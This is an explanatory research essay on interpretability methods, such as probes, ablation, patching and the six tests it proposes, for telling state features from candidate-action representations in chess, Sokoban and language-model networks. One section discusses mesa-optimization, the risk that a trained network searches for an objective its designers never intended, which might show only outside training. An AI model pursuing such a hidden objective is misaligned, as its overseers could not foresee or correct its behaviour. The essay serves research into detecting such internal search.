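# Telling state features that predict an action apart from represented candidate actions in neural networks

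## Networks, actions and the question of internal search

A neural network that chooses actions takes a description of a situation as input and outputs a score for each possible action, such as each move in chess, each direction in a maze or each word that might continue a sentence. The network computes many intermediate numbers to produce these scores. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers encode and how they shape behaviour, can often predict the action from numbers computed well before the final output.

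Some patterns of numbers inside a network predict its action because they describe a situation that happens to favour that action. For example, if the opponent's king has no safe square to move to, a check is probably a good move. These patterns are state features. Other patterns, called candidate representations, may represent an action as an option that the network can score and then keep or drop. The claim that a network searches internally, roughly as a chess engine works through lines of play, requires candidate representations, and it is easy to mistake a state feature for one when it predicts the move equally well.

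### One chess position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle that makes a good running example. White is to move, and the only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4.

Jenner and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. In ordinary play, Leela uses a hand-written tree search that plays out many continuations and calls the network at each position it reaches. The researchers left out the search, gave the network a board and read off its move after a single pass. Anything like looking ahead would then have to happen inside the network.

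Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or word fragment. Each list has 768 numbers. At the start, the list for g6 encodes little beyond what stands on g6. The lists then pass through 15 layers. In each layer, a component called attention carries information between squares, a second component transforms each square's list separately, and both add their results to the existing lists. The numbers at any stage are called the network's activations, and by the late layers the activations at g6 can reflect the whole board.

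A single one of those numbers rarely has one clear meaning, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In practice this is usually a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of the 768 numbers, and the feature is "on" to the degree that the activations line up with that weighting. In the running position, for example, there might be a feature for "a white rook could give check from h4". The causal requirement is demanding, and people often use the word "feature" for anything they can read out of the activations.

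At the end the network computes a logit, a raw score, for every possible move, using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of move a, then

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. Raising one logit by 0.7 and leaving the rest alone roughly doubles the odds of that move. The whole mapping from a board to these probabilities is the network's policy.

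### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. The researcher runs the network on thousands of chess positions, saves the activations at a chosen layer and square, and labels each saved list with a property of interest, such as whether the king is in check or which move the network went on to play. The probe is trained to predict the label from the activations while the network's weights stay fixed, and is then tested on held-out positions. Simple probes are safer because a powerful one can compute the property from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore often train a second probe on random labels to see how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity.

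Probes only read activations, while ablation removes part of them and lets the rest of the computation run. The researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average, or subtracts only its component along a direction w, which turns an activation h into h − (h·w / |w|²) w. If the logit for knight to g6 then drops, the removed part was contributing to it. If the logit doesn't change, the network may still use the removed information, since Barez and colleagues point out that copies of it elsewhere may preserve the behaviour.

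Patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. For the running position, Jenner and colleagues made a second board with a small change on h6 and ran the network on both boards. They then copied the activations at one square and one layer from the altered board's run into the original's, and measured how far the odds of the winning move fell. In the early layers the swap mattered most at h6, the only square where the boards differ. In the middle layers it mattered most at h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers at g6. So the network stores something at h4 that its choice of knight to g6 depends on, but patching alone is not enough to identify it.

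### Search as producing, evaluating and selecting

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea that training might produce a network that searches its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Internal search means producing several candidates, evaluating them and selecting among them. The definition depends on a system's inner workings, regardless of its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because the search was done by the person who designed it. Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that the paper had settled on a deliberately mechanistic definition.

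Hubinger and colleagues call a network a mesa-optimizer when training produces one that is itself an optimizer. They worry about its objective, because training rewards good results without directly setting what the network optimizes for. A network could therefore search competently for something its designers never intended, and this might show only in situations unlike those in training. Finding the candidate actions and their scores would give researchers a way to study that objective. If they mistook state features for candidate actions, they would conclude that a network has a search, and perhaps a goal, that it does not have.

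Why would training favour search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has a total P of optimizing effort to spend. Building a network that can do x units of optimizing for itself at run time costs f(x) of that effort, and the remainder spreads over the N situations. Each situation then gets

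(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and x matters more, so varied environments should favour networks that search as they run. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are questionable. It gives chess as a plausible case, suggesting that a network trained to play well without a built-in search would have to learn something like one.

Leela's network comes close to that case, since Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess for the network alone. Strong play does not show that it searches, though. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that, for each position in games the engine plays against itself, training pushes the policy towards the share of visits that the external search gave each move. A network might match those shares by repeating some of the search, or by learning to guess the outcome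 from the look of the position. An August 2022 forum post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues that training should usually favour something other than search, because search uses compute and memory at run time, and gradient descent works within a fixed budget of both, with no strong pressure towards short programs.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) raises a different difficulty, which is that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process builds an option, gets feedback on its quality and tries another, and only the final output counts. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its course from its sensor readings and never has a second trajectory to compare with its current one. Hubinger and colleagues had restricted their definition to selection. Demski thought this choice was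 not obviously right, because a controller can achieve a lot without representing any alternatives. One kind of process can also contain the other. A conventional chess program acts as a controller in the game, since every move it plays is final, but it uses a selection process to choose each move.

Demski offered selection and control as loose clusters and was still somewhat confused about them at the end of the post, but the contrast applies well to activations. A selection process has to represent its options somewhere, whereas a controller can run on state features alone.

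The forum post *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) starts from the same picture of a process that generates candidates, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to narrow them down, but adds that people often search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player, for example, may look for threats first, because any workable plan has to deal with them. If a network did the same, an activation that encodes a threat would both describe the board and serve as an item in the search, even though it doesn't represent a move. Researchers who looked only for candidate moves could miss this kind of search.

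Scoring every action in the final logits is not enough to count as search. An image classifier also scores every label and returns the highest, and NicholasKees and janus cite it as a process that narrows many possibilities to one without seeming to be the sort of optimization people worry about. To count as searching, a network must represent candidate actions before the final logits, and those representations must affect which action it produces. A comment in the draft notes *Searching for Search (old)* states the second requirement for future states: if a network evaluates a future state during search, some causal chain should run from the activations that represent that state to the activations that produce the action.

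### Does search dissolve into heuristics?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and information moves through them in one direction, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it answers. Textbook search algorithms, by contrast, loop for as long as they need to. Layers also do not share weights, so a transformer that needs the same evaluation function at layers 5 and 9 has to learn it twice, as NicholasKees and janus observe. One could argue that a 15-layer network replaces the loop with a short series of learned shortcuts, and that these are still heuristics rather than search, even if they imitate a few search steps. NicholasKees and janus leave open that transformers may be nothing more than "a giant bag of heuristics".

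This is a good reason not to expect a miniature tree search inside Leela's network, but a weaker reason to doubt that the network represents candidate moves. The cap applies only to sequential steps, and each layer updates all 64 squares at once, so the architecture allows a network to represent several moves in parallel and compare them crudely, which would meet the definition. Hand-written chess engines also use heuristics to evaluate positions, and they still search. The right question therefore seems to be whether some parts of the network represent options and others score them, rather than whether the parts are heuristics.

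The cap is also looser for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. In a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) discussed recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. These agents solve levels better when they get up to ten extra rounds of processing before their first move, although they weren't trained to use the extra rounds. Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that such networks hold candidate plans together with evaluations of them, and that probes could detect both.

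### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a probe on the middle-layer activations at g6 predicts the move that Leela's network will play nearly every time, and predicts knight to g6 in the running example. This accuracy would be consistent with any of three explanations. The probe may have found a candidate representation. It may instead have found state features from which the move follows: that a knight can reach g6, that Black must capture it, and that the rook has a clear path to h4. Or the network may have already selected the move, in which case the probe is reading a commitment signal, the chosen move on its way to the output.

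The network may not even use what the probe reads. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that recover "king safety" from the chess network AlphaZero but might be tracking the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides a clearer case from language models. When models completed rhyming couplets, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line began. When Ma and Rui patched in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B often switched the second line to the new rhyme, but almost nothing changed in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, despite the strong probe results.

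Patching can show that the network uses an activation, but not whether that activation represents a candidate action or a feature of the state. The activations at h4 affect the choice of knight to g6, but this would be true whether they represented "rook to h4" as a move in a line under evaluation or only the fact that h4 is a dangerous square for Black.

Tracking how the policy changes from layer to layer has the same weakness. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer, to see which move the network would play if the later layers contributed nothing. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from queen moves to greedy captures and checks, then to a quiet rook move. The correct knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. A single estimate revised at each layer would produce the same sequence without any two moves being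 compared, so the sequence doesn't show that the network tried and rejected options.

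## Two reasons an activation can predict the chosen action

We need fairly exact definitions to tell state features from candidate representations, because a description of the board can include a move, and a candidate move can depend heavily on the board.

### State features and candidate representations

An activation pattern is a state feature if it tracks some property of the current situation and later layers use it as information about that property. An observer must be able to check the property without knowing what the network will do. A state feature does not have to predict any action. If it does, that is because the policy responds regularly to the property.

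In chess, a threat is a state feature. Whether a black bishop attacks White's knight, for example, depends only on where the pieces stand. Similarly, an agent in a maze may have a feature that is active when the exit is a few squares to its right. This feature will predict a step to the right if the agent has learned to head for exits.

Legal-move features are more confusing because nobody can describe one without mentioning a move. For example, a legal-move feature for knight to g6 is on when the rules allow the knight to go there. But the rules and the arrangement of the pieces determine whether the move is legal, whether or not any player has thought of it.

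A candidate representation has to meet four conditions:

- It stands for one action, or one sequence of actions, as opposed to the others available.
- The network sometimes produces it and then does something else.
- Some later computation evaluates it, with a result that depends on the situation.
- That result affects how much probability the action gets.

Suppose that in the middle layers of Leela's network one pattern represents knight to g6 and another represents a queen check. Later layers compute that the king can escape the check but not the mate that follows the knight move, so the logit of the queen check falls. Both patterns would then be candidate representations, even though the network doesn't choose the queen check.

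These definitions concern what a pattern does over many inputs. A single run in which a pattern was active and a move followed can't show that the network would have dropped the move if it had evaluated the move poorly.

### A threatened piece

Suppose a network plays a board game in which one of its pieces is under threat in half of all positions. It moves the piece in 90% of those positions and in 20% of the rest. Out of 100 positions, this gives:

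| | Piece moves | Piece stays |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 45 | 5 |
| Not threatened | 10 | 40 |

An observer who always guesses "moves", the more common action, will be right 55 times. One who reads only the threat feature, guessing "moves" when it is on and "stays" when it is off, will be right 45 + 40 = 85 times.

The threat feature improves the prediction a lot, even though it does not specify any action. A threatened knight may have up to eight moves, and the feature is the same whichever one the network chooses. In five positions the network leaves the piece where it is, perhaps because it can make a bigger threat of its own. The link between being threatened and moving comes from the policy, so in a variant of chess where each player tries to lose all their pieces, the same feature would probably predict that the piece stays put.

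The accuracy also depends on which positions the observer collects. If the piece were under threat in only 10% of them, the network would move it 27% of the time, so always guessing "stays" would be right in 73% of positions. Predicting the move from the threat would be right in 81%. The feature's advantage would shrink from 30 percentage points to 8, even though the network had not changed.

A second network could have the same table but contain an activation that represents moving the piece to safety. The network produces this activation in the half of positions where the piece is threatened, compares moving with staying, and chooses to move 90% of the time. In the other half, it moves the piece in 20% of positions for reasons that don't involve this activation. A probe on the activation would also score 85%, and it could make its mistakes in exactly the same positions. So a complete record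 of when the activation was on and what the network did could be identical for a state feature and a candidate representation.

Genuine candidates can also predict the move much less accurately than threats do. If a network produces three candidates in every position and plays each equally often, any given candidate is the chosen move only a third of the time. A researcher who ranked activations by how well they predicted the move would miss these candidates and select threats and commitment signals instead.

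### Why more statistics do not help

A stricter test would check whether an activation still helps to predict the move when the observer already knows the position. If it does, it might seem to contain information about the choice as well as the board.

The trouble is that the position already fixes the activation. Write x for the network's whole input and h = f(x) for the activation that the input produces. The policy is also a function of x, so

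P(a | x, h) = P(a | x).

Anyone who knows the input x can compute the activation h by running the network, so learning h tells them nothing new about the action. This is true of threat features, candidate representations and commitment signals. For a recurrent network, x has to include the earlier observations as well as the present one. If the network samples its action from the policy, the random draw happens after h is computed, so knowing h as well as x doesn't help predict the outcome.

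*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about language models. It treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the threatened-piece example, the uncertainty about whether the piece moves is 0.99 bits, and knowing whether it is threatened removes about 0.40 bits. The paper proves that the activations of BERT, a language model, cannot provide more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because processing data can lose information but never add any (the data-processing inequality). If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations provide as much information about the grammar as the sentence does.

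Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this that researchers using a perfect probe learn about language, not about the network's representations. For a game-playing network, the parallel conclusion would be that a perfect probe measures how well the position determines the move, which an observer could learn without inspecting the network.

Actual probes are far from perfect, so the statistical approach still has some use. A property can be hard to compute from the raw input but easy to read from an activation. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers a measure for an observer with limited data, under which processing can increase the information available. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) seems closer to what is needed here, because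 it measures what a probe can extract from an activation beyond what it can extract from a chosen baseline.

When a probe predicts moves from activations, the baseline might be a probe on the raw board. Beating it would show that the network computed something useful while choosing its move, but that could be a state feature. For example, a simple probe can't compute from the positions of the pieces whether one attacks another, so an activation that represents the threat explicitly will improve its predictions.

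Adding the threat to the baseline leaves the same problem for other activations. Suppose another activation separates the 45 threatened positions in which the piece moves from the 5 in which it stays, raising accuracy from 85% to 90%. That activation might represent the result of evaluating a candidate action, or it might represent whether the piece has a safe square to go to. A researcher could add the safe square to the baseline too, but as long as the baseline leaves out part of the situation, any remaining gain could come from another state feature. Once the baseline includes the whole situation in a form the probe can use, even an activation that represents a candidate can't improve accuracy.

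The difference therefore has to lie in what produces an activation and what uses it. A threat feature is computed from the attackers and the squares they cover. Any later computation that depends on threats can use it, including those that score the threatened piece's moves, its defenders' moves, and the whole position. A representation of knight to g6 as a candidate move comes from a computation that proposes moves, some of them bad, and feeds a computation that evaluates that specific move.

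Interventions can reveal these connections because they set h to a value other than f(x). A researcher can turn on a threat feature when the input contains no threat, a combination that no input would produce, and see what changes downstream. Such tests can still miss things, depending on how they are designed.

### Predicting what Sokoban agents will do

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well agents' actions can be predicted when researchers know which agents plan. They used reinforcement learning to train four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by simulating sequences of moves with a learned model of the game before they act. The third, DRC, is a recurrent network with no such model, but it plays better with extra computation, as a planner would.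 The fourth, IMPALA, has no model and shows no sign of planning.

A separate predictor was trained for each agent on up to 50,000 recorded steps. It predicted the agent's next five actions from the current board and action, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The training was then repeated with some of the agent's inner state added to the input. For MuZero, adding the simulated sequence that its search had visited most often raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Adding Thinker's simulations helped by a similar amount. Adding DRC's hidden states or IMPALA's final convolutional layer improved accuracy only moderately.

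Chung and colleagues saw two possible explanations for the moderate gains and left the question to later work. The activations might store plans, or they might represent the current state in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board. The gain for IMPALA seems to favour the second explanation, at least in part, because Chung and colleagues had classed IMPALA as a non-planning agent and suggested in advance that its activations might be only a compact description of the state. If such a description can improve the predictions for IMPALA, it can presumably do the same for DRC.

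MuZero's simulated sequences are candidates, since its designers wrote the search that produces and compares them. But the predictor received only the top-ranked sequence from a search of 100 simulations, which is closer to a commitment signal than to a typical candidate. That sequence is not quite a commitment, because MuZero searches again at every step and may switch to a different one.

Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that a sequence of moves can predict an agent's behaviour very well without playing any part in its decision. They ran DRC and IMPALA forward inside a learned copy of the game, which the agents never used when choosing their actions, and gave the predictor the resulting moves. As long as the copy was accurate, the predictions were better than those for MuZero and Thinker from their own plans.

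The main follow-up, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), studied DRC directly. It defined plans as sequences of potential future actions, and counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted. For each square, the paper's probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did much better on the agent's activations than on the raw observation.

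That comparison makes it unlikely that the probes worked out the answers themselves, but the activations could still just describe the state in an easier-to-read form. The labels add to the uncertainty because Bush and colleagues could assign them only from what the agent went on to do, so a square where the agent considered pushing a box but decided against it gets the same label as one it never considered. Bush and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that the agent revised its plans, and intervened on the activations to see whether its behaviour changed. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) later traced future moves to particular channels of a Sokoban network and studied the weights that connect them. This comes much closer to investigating what produces an activation and what uses it.

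A probe can also do some of the planning itself. To address this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a decoder that reads a language model's route through a grid from a fixed set of activations, predicting all the steps at once. A decoder that predicted them one at a time could use each step to predict the next, and so produce a sensible route from activations that only weakly specify one.

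Finding predictive activations also seems to be the easier part of the work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms internal plans. Without web access or the results of Bush and colleagues, the agents recovered 75.8% of those results on average. They did best on the probing results and had more trouble turning the concepts they found into effective interventions or deeper explanations of the mechanism.

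### Permitted, predicted, valued and committed

An activation can carry information about a particular action without representing it as an option. It may encode that the rules permit the action, that the network predicts it, what value the network assigns to it, or that the network has already selected it.

Psychologists have long distinguished between permitted actions and considered ones. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. For example, a flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting. Earlier psychologists had held that a postbox attracts a person only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords posting, and that this is different from its temporary attraction for someone holding a letter. Similarly, a legal-move feature stays active whether or not the network has any use for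 the move, and a typical chess position has dozens of legal moves that no sensible search would spend time on.

A prediction is wrong if the predicted action doesn't happen, as when a network predicts that Black will capture on g6 and Black does something else. But a network can evaluate a queen check and reject it without error, because candidate actions exist partly so that a search can reject them. Networks may also predict their own later actions. Bush and colleagues used labels that describe such actions, so an activation that matches the labels could be a forecast that follows from a choice already made.

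An activation may represent an action's value rather than the action itself. For example, some activations may track how good knight to g6 is, and they would predict the move well because strong networks tend to play good moves. A search needs candidate actions as well as their values, and it has to compare those values. A value that the network learned in training and merely recalls may reach the output without any comparison in the earlier layers. An action can also be a candidate even if its value is very low.

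Commitment signals predict the chosen action best, because they appear after selection is over. Some of them would not count as representations under one recent philosophical account. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes representations from "triggers", which reliably bring about one specific behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, the muscle contracts, but Ward thinks it adds nothing to describe the firing as a command to contract. A state in the premotor cortex that leads to grasping is different, because it can bring about a grasp through different finger movements, depending on the object and the hand's starting position. Ward counts a state as a directive representation only if it has this kind of flexibility.

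On this account, a late activation whose only effect is to raise the logit for knight to g6 looks like a trigger. The account is less helpful for identifying candidates, because a pattern for a single move may have only one way to produce that move. The pattern is a candidate because an evaluation comes between it and the move, so the move may not follow. Ward's condition fits plans better, since several move orders might achieve one aim, such as getting a rook to h4.

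The same direction in the activations could also represent different things at different layers. For example, it might represent a candidate action at layer 8 and the decision at layer 14. Anyone who claims that a direction represents a candidate action should therefore specify the layers where this holds.

### One legal move, and a stored table

Two extreme cases test the definitions. Suppose a network plays Black in the running chess puzzle after knight to g6, when the capture is the only legal move. The formula that turns logits into probabilities sums over legal moves only, so the capture gets a probability of 1 whatever its logit is. Every activation in the network then "predicts" the capture perfectly, including one that tracks an irrelevant pawn.

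An activation can't be classified from this position alone, because the definitions depend on what the same pattern does in other positions. If the network also produces it where there are several legal moves, evaluates the capture there and sometimes rejects it, then the pattern is a candidate representation, even here, where the capture has no rivals. The network still isn't searching in the forced position, because a search needs at least two candidates. Removing the pattern can't change the move when only one is legal, but it might still have a large effect on the raw logit. An experimenter who measured only the moves would wrongly conclude that the pattern does nothing.

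The other extreme is a policy stored as a lookup table. If someone ran a searching network on every possible chess position and recorded its moves, a second network could implement the list with one detector for each position, connected to the logit of the stored move. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build this, but the two networks would have the same policy, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play.

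The detector for the running position predicts knight to g6 perfectly. It is a state feature because it detects a property of the board, that it is in exactly this position. The signal it sends to the output is a commitment signal. The table has no candidate representations, since no step evaluates the stored move, and the network never produces that move and then plays a different one. All the search happened earlier, when someone ran the first network to fill in the table.

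A richer table is harder to classify. It could store a score for every legal move in each position and leave the output stage to pick the highest. Looking up a score can be a way of evaluating a move. Chess programs, for example, store ready-made evaluations of many endgames, and they can search in those positions by trying a move and looking up the position it leads to. That procedure represents the move before it has a score. The richer table gives all the scores as soon as the position is looked up, and no earlier activation represents any of the moves, so it doesn't meet the definition. But this is a close case, and a real network could easily combine the two, with memorized responses to familiar openings and some form of comparison elsewhere. The right classification may then differ between groups of positions.

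### Can one activation do both jobs?

So far the two definitions have looked like alternatives, but an activation might satisfy both. The best-developed case for this comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, named a class of signals after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Applied to neural networks, the objection runs as follows:

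1. A representation is descriptive if it has to match the world. A grocery list used as an inventory is at fault when it doesn't match what is in the bag.
2. A representation is directive if its function is to make the world match it. When someone uses the same list for shopping, a mismatch is the fault of what is in the bag.
3. A single signal can be both at once. A hen's food call works properly only if there is food where the hen is, and its function is to bring the chicks there to eat. The chicks don't first form a belief about food and then work out what to do, because the call leads directly to action.
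4. Perceiving what one can do is a case of this. Gibson wrote that an affordance points both ways, to the environment and to the observer. Millikan adds that representing a possible action is useful only if it sometimes leads to the action, which makes the representation directive.
5. Training keeps an activation in a game-playing network only because of its effect on the outputs, so its activations are likely to resemble the hen's call.

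If all this is right, an activation can often both describe the state and represent an action. A legal-move feature, for example, would describe the board and also make the network more likely to choose that move.

Researchers can test an activation's two roles separately even if, as the objection rightly says, one activation can have both. Millikan points out that the hen's call has two different contents, that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. Either can fail without the other, since the hen may call where there is no food and the chicks may ignore an accurate call. In a network, a researcher can change the board to see whether the activation tracks the property, and can change the activation while leaving the board alone to see whether the action changes accordingly. An activation with both roles should pass both tests, and the size of each effect would show how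 much each role contributes.

Representing a candidate action also requires much more than being directive. The hen's call presents no alternatives, and the chicks act on it without evaluating it. Millikan considers such signals more primitive than separate beliefs and desires because an animal can use them without practical reasoning. A network made up entirely of pushmi-pullyu signals would be what Demski calls a controller, a system in which each situation leads straight to a response. So even if an activation is shown to be partly directive, it may not represent an option that the network could turn down.

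Millikan's argument about possible actions also seems too hasty when applied to games. Millikan says there is no reason to represent what can be done unless representing it sometimes leads to doing it. But a chess player has good reason to represent the opponent's possible moves, mostly to prevent them. A legal-move feature for one's own side might likewise help to rule moves out or to measure how much freedom a piece has. Gibson disagrees with Millikan here, since he firmly separated the affordance of the postbox from anyone's inclination to use it.

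Millikan cites work by Marc Jeannerod indicating that imagining a movement and performing it partly share a dedicated area of the brain. Jeannerod suggested that people imagine an action without carrying it out by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways. If networks worked like this, a candidate and a commitment signal could be the same pattern, inhibited only when it is a candidate. The definitions can allow for this because they depend on what happens to the pattern downstream. But a researcher could not tell the two apart by comparing only the patterns, and would have to find the inhibition.

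How common mixed signals are depends partly on theory. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then on the standard theories that derive content from biological function, all representations must be. Artiga sees this as a problem for the idea. If all representations were pushmi-pullyu, the label would no longer sort a network's activations into groups, and the useful questions would again be where a pattern comes from, what evaluates it and whether the network can reject it. Othello-GPT's legal-move features are a good test case for these questions because they describe what the rules permit, and the network is trained to output legal moves.

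## Tests proposed for separating a description from an option

A researcher who finds an activation that predicts a move still has to work out what produces it and what uses it. One starting point is the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban agent DRC: forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and being guided by them. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning required an explicit model of the environment, but these conditions require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Bush and colleagues addressed the first condition with probes, the second by looking for signs of revised plans, and the third with interventions.

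These conditions apply to a whole agent, so meeting them doesn't show what a single activation represents. They also don't require more than one plan. An agent that worked out one route, checked it and followed it would meet all three, but internal search requires several candidates. Evaluation is probably the hardest of the three to establish. Bush and colleagues' evidence for it is mostly qualitative. They give examples in which the agent's apparent route changes, but a route could also change because the network had arrived at a better description of the board.

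The six tests below are narrower, and they are not an agreed checklist. Some come from Bush and colleagues, and some from neuroscientists, who have long argued about whether brain cells encode a stimulus, a planned movement or the value of a movement. The rest are inferences from the definitions of state features and candidate representations.

### Why a causal effect is not enough

The simplest test is to change an activation and see whether the action changes. The test rules out activations that the network doesn't use, but state features pass it as easily as candidates do. In the threatened-piece example, turning on the threat feature where there was no threat would raise the chance of a move from 20% to 90% if later layers responded as they do to real threats, even though the feature doesn't specify a move.

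A better test has to examine either the details of the effect, such as how many actions change, or other evidence, such as whether similar activations appear for actions the network rejects.

### Six tests and their predictions

| Test | Result expected from a state feature | Result expected from a candidate representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rejected options: look for actions the network doesn't take, before it chooses | The activation follows the situation. Only legal-move features single out rejected actions, and they do so for every permitted action | Patterns for some rejected actions are present, then lose out |
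| 2. Same threat, two replies: compare matched situations | The activation is the same whichever reply is in question | Each reply has its own pattern |
| 3. Selective edit: change the activation and measure everything downstream | Several actions shift together, and so does the network's later description of the situation | One action's logit shifts, and the description of the situation stays the same |
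| 4. Consequences: change how well the action would turn out | The activation follows the property it describes, whatever the outcome of the action | The activation, or a score attached to it, rises or falls with the outcome |
| 5. Competition: strengthen one pattern and watch the others | Other patterns stay the same, unless they describe incompatible facts | Rival options weaken |
| 6. Shared format: compare the patterns for different actions | Different properties have unrelated patterns | The patterns have a common structure, so one later computation can evaluate them all |

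No single test is enough. A legal-move feature for a move that the network rejects is active before the choice, is specific to one reply, and may well have the same format as other legal-move features. But it should fail the consequences test, because a move stays legal however badly it would turn out. A commitment signal distinguishes between replies, and editing it shifts a single action, but it fails the test for rejected options because rejected actions have no commitment signal. The main evidence for an option is therefore that the same activation passes both of these tests at the same layer.

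### Controls for the probes

Most of these tests begin with a probe, and a probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. One safeguard is to compare it with a baseline probe that reads the network's raw input. DRC's input describes each square of the board with 7 numbers, and each of its layers keeps 32 numbers per square. Bush and colleagues' smallest probe read the 32 numbers at one square and scored five classes (up, down, left, right and never), which took 160 adjustable weights. A larger probe read a block of nine squares and had 1,440 weights. The baseline probes read the same squares from the raw input.

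A baseline probe that reads one square has almost no information about the rest of the board, whereas the network can move information to that square from elsewhere. That information may still be a fact about the board, such as that a clear path to a target starts at that square.

A second baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Random layers still mix information from neighbouring squares and spread it over many numbers, so a simple probe can sometimes read properties from them that it couldn't read from the raw board. Suppose a probe scores 40% on the raw input, 60% on the untrained network and 85% on the trained one. Then 20 of the 45 extra points would come from the mixing and 25 from what the network learned. This comparison can't separate state features from candidates either, since training could produce both.

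A control task checks a probe's capacity using random labels assigned by a fixed rule. In Sokoban, for example, each arrangement of walls and boxes around a square might get a random direction that stays the same every time the arrangement appears. The result to report is the gap between the probe's scores on the real and random labels.

A more specific control for candidate actions would be to train a probe on one agent's activations to predict another agent's moves. Two strong agents usually agree, so the comparison should use only positions where they choose different moves. If the probe predicts the other agent's moves as well as it predicts the first agent's, it is probably decoding a description of the situation from which either move can be guessed. This control is an inference, and even a probe that predicts the network's own move better could have found either a candidate or a commitment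 signal.

Testing a probe on a network where the answer is known also helps. Garriga-Alonso planned to build toy models with a known representation of reward, check whether probes could find it, and then move on to more realistic networks. It was very easy to see how the early toy models planned, and Garriga-Alonso came to regard them as unrealistic. A probe that fails on a toy model is a poor tool, but one that succeeds may still fail on a network that nobody designed.

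### Options that lose

The test for rejected options has a well-known precedent in work on monkeys. *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices* (Cisek and Kalaska, 2010) describes an experiment the pair published in 2005 on the dorsal premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare arm movements. A monkey saw two possible targets in opposite directions. The targets disappeared, and after a delay a coloured cue indicated which was correct without showing its location. The monkey then waited for a signal before reaching.

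Many cells in this area are most active before reaches in one direction. Cisek and Kalaska sorted the cells by preferred direction and found that two groups were active during the delay, one for each possible reach. Once the colour cue appeared, activity for the correct direction grew stronger and activity for the other was suppressed. The cells responded to the target locations in 70 milliseconds, and their activity began to predict the monkey's choice after 110 to 130 milliseconds.

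The two groups of cells might have represented the targets rather than prepared reaches. Cisek and Kalaska point out that the task allowed the monkey to store both locations in a general-purpose memory and convert only one into a movement after the cue. They favour the interpretation that the monkey prepared both movements, because the activity was in the system that prepares and guides the reach it eventually makes. This argument rightly considers what uses the activity, but it isn't conclusive, because the same review reports that cells in this area can first seem to encode a stimulus and later a movement.

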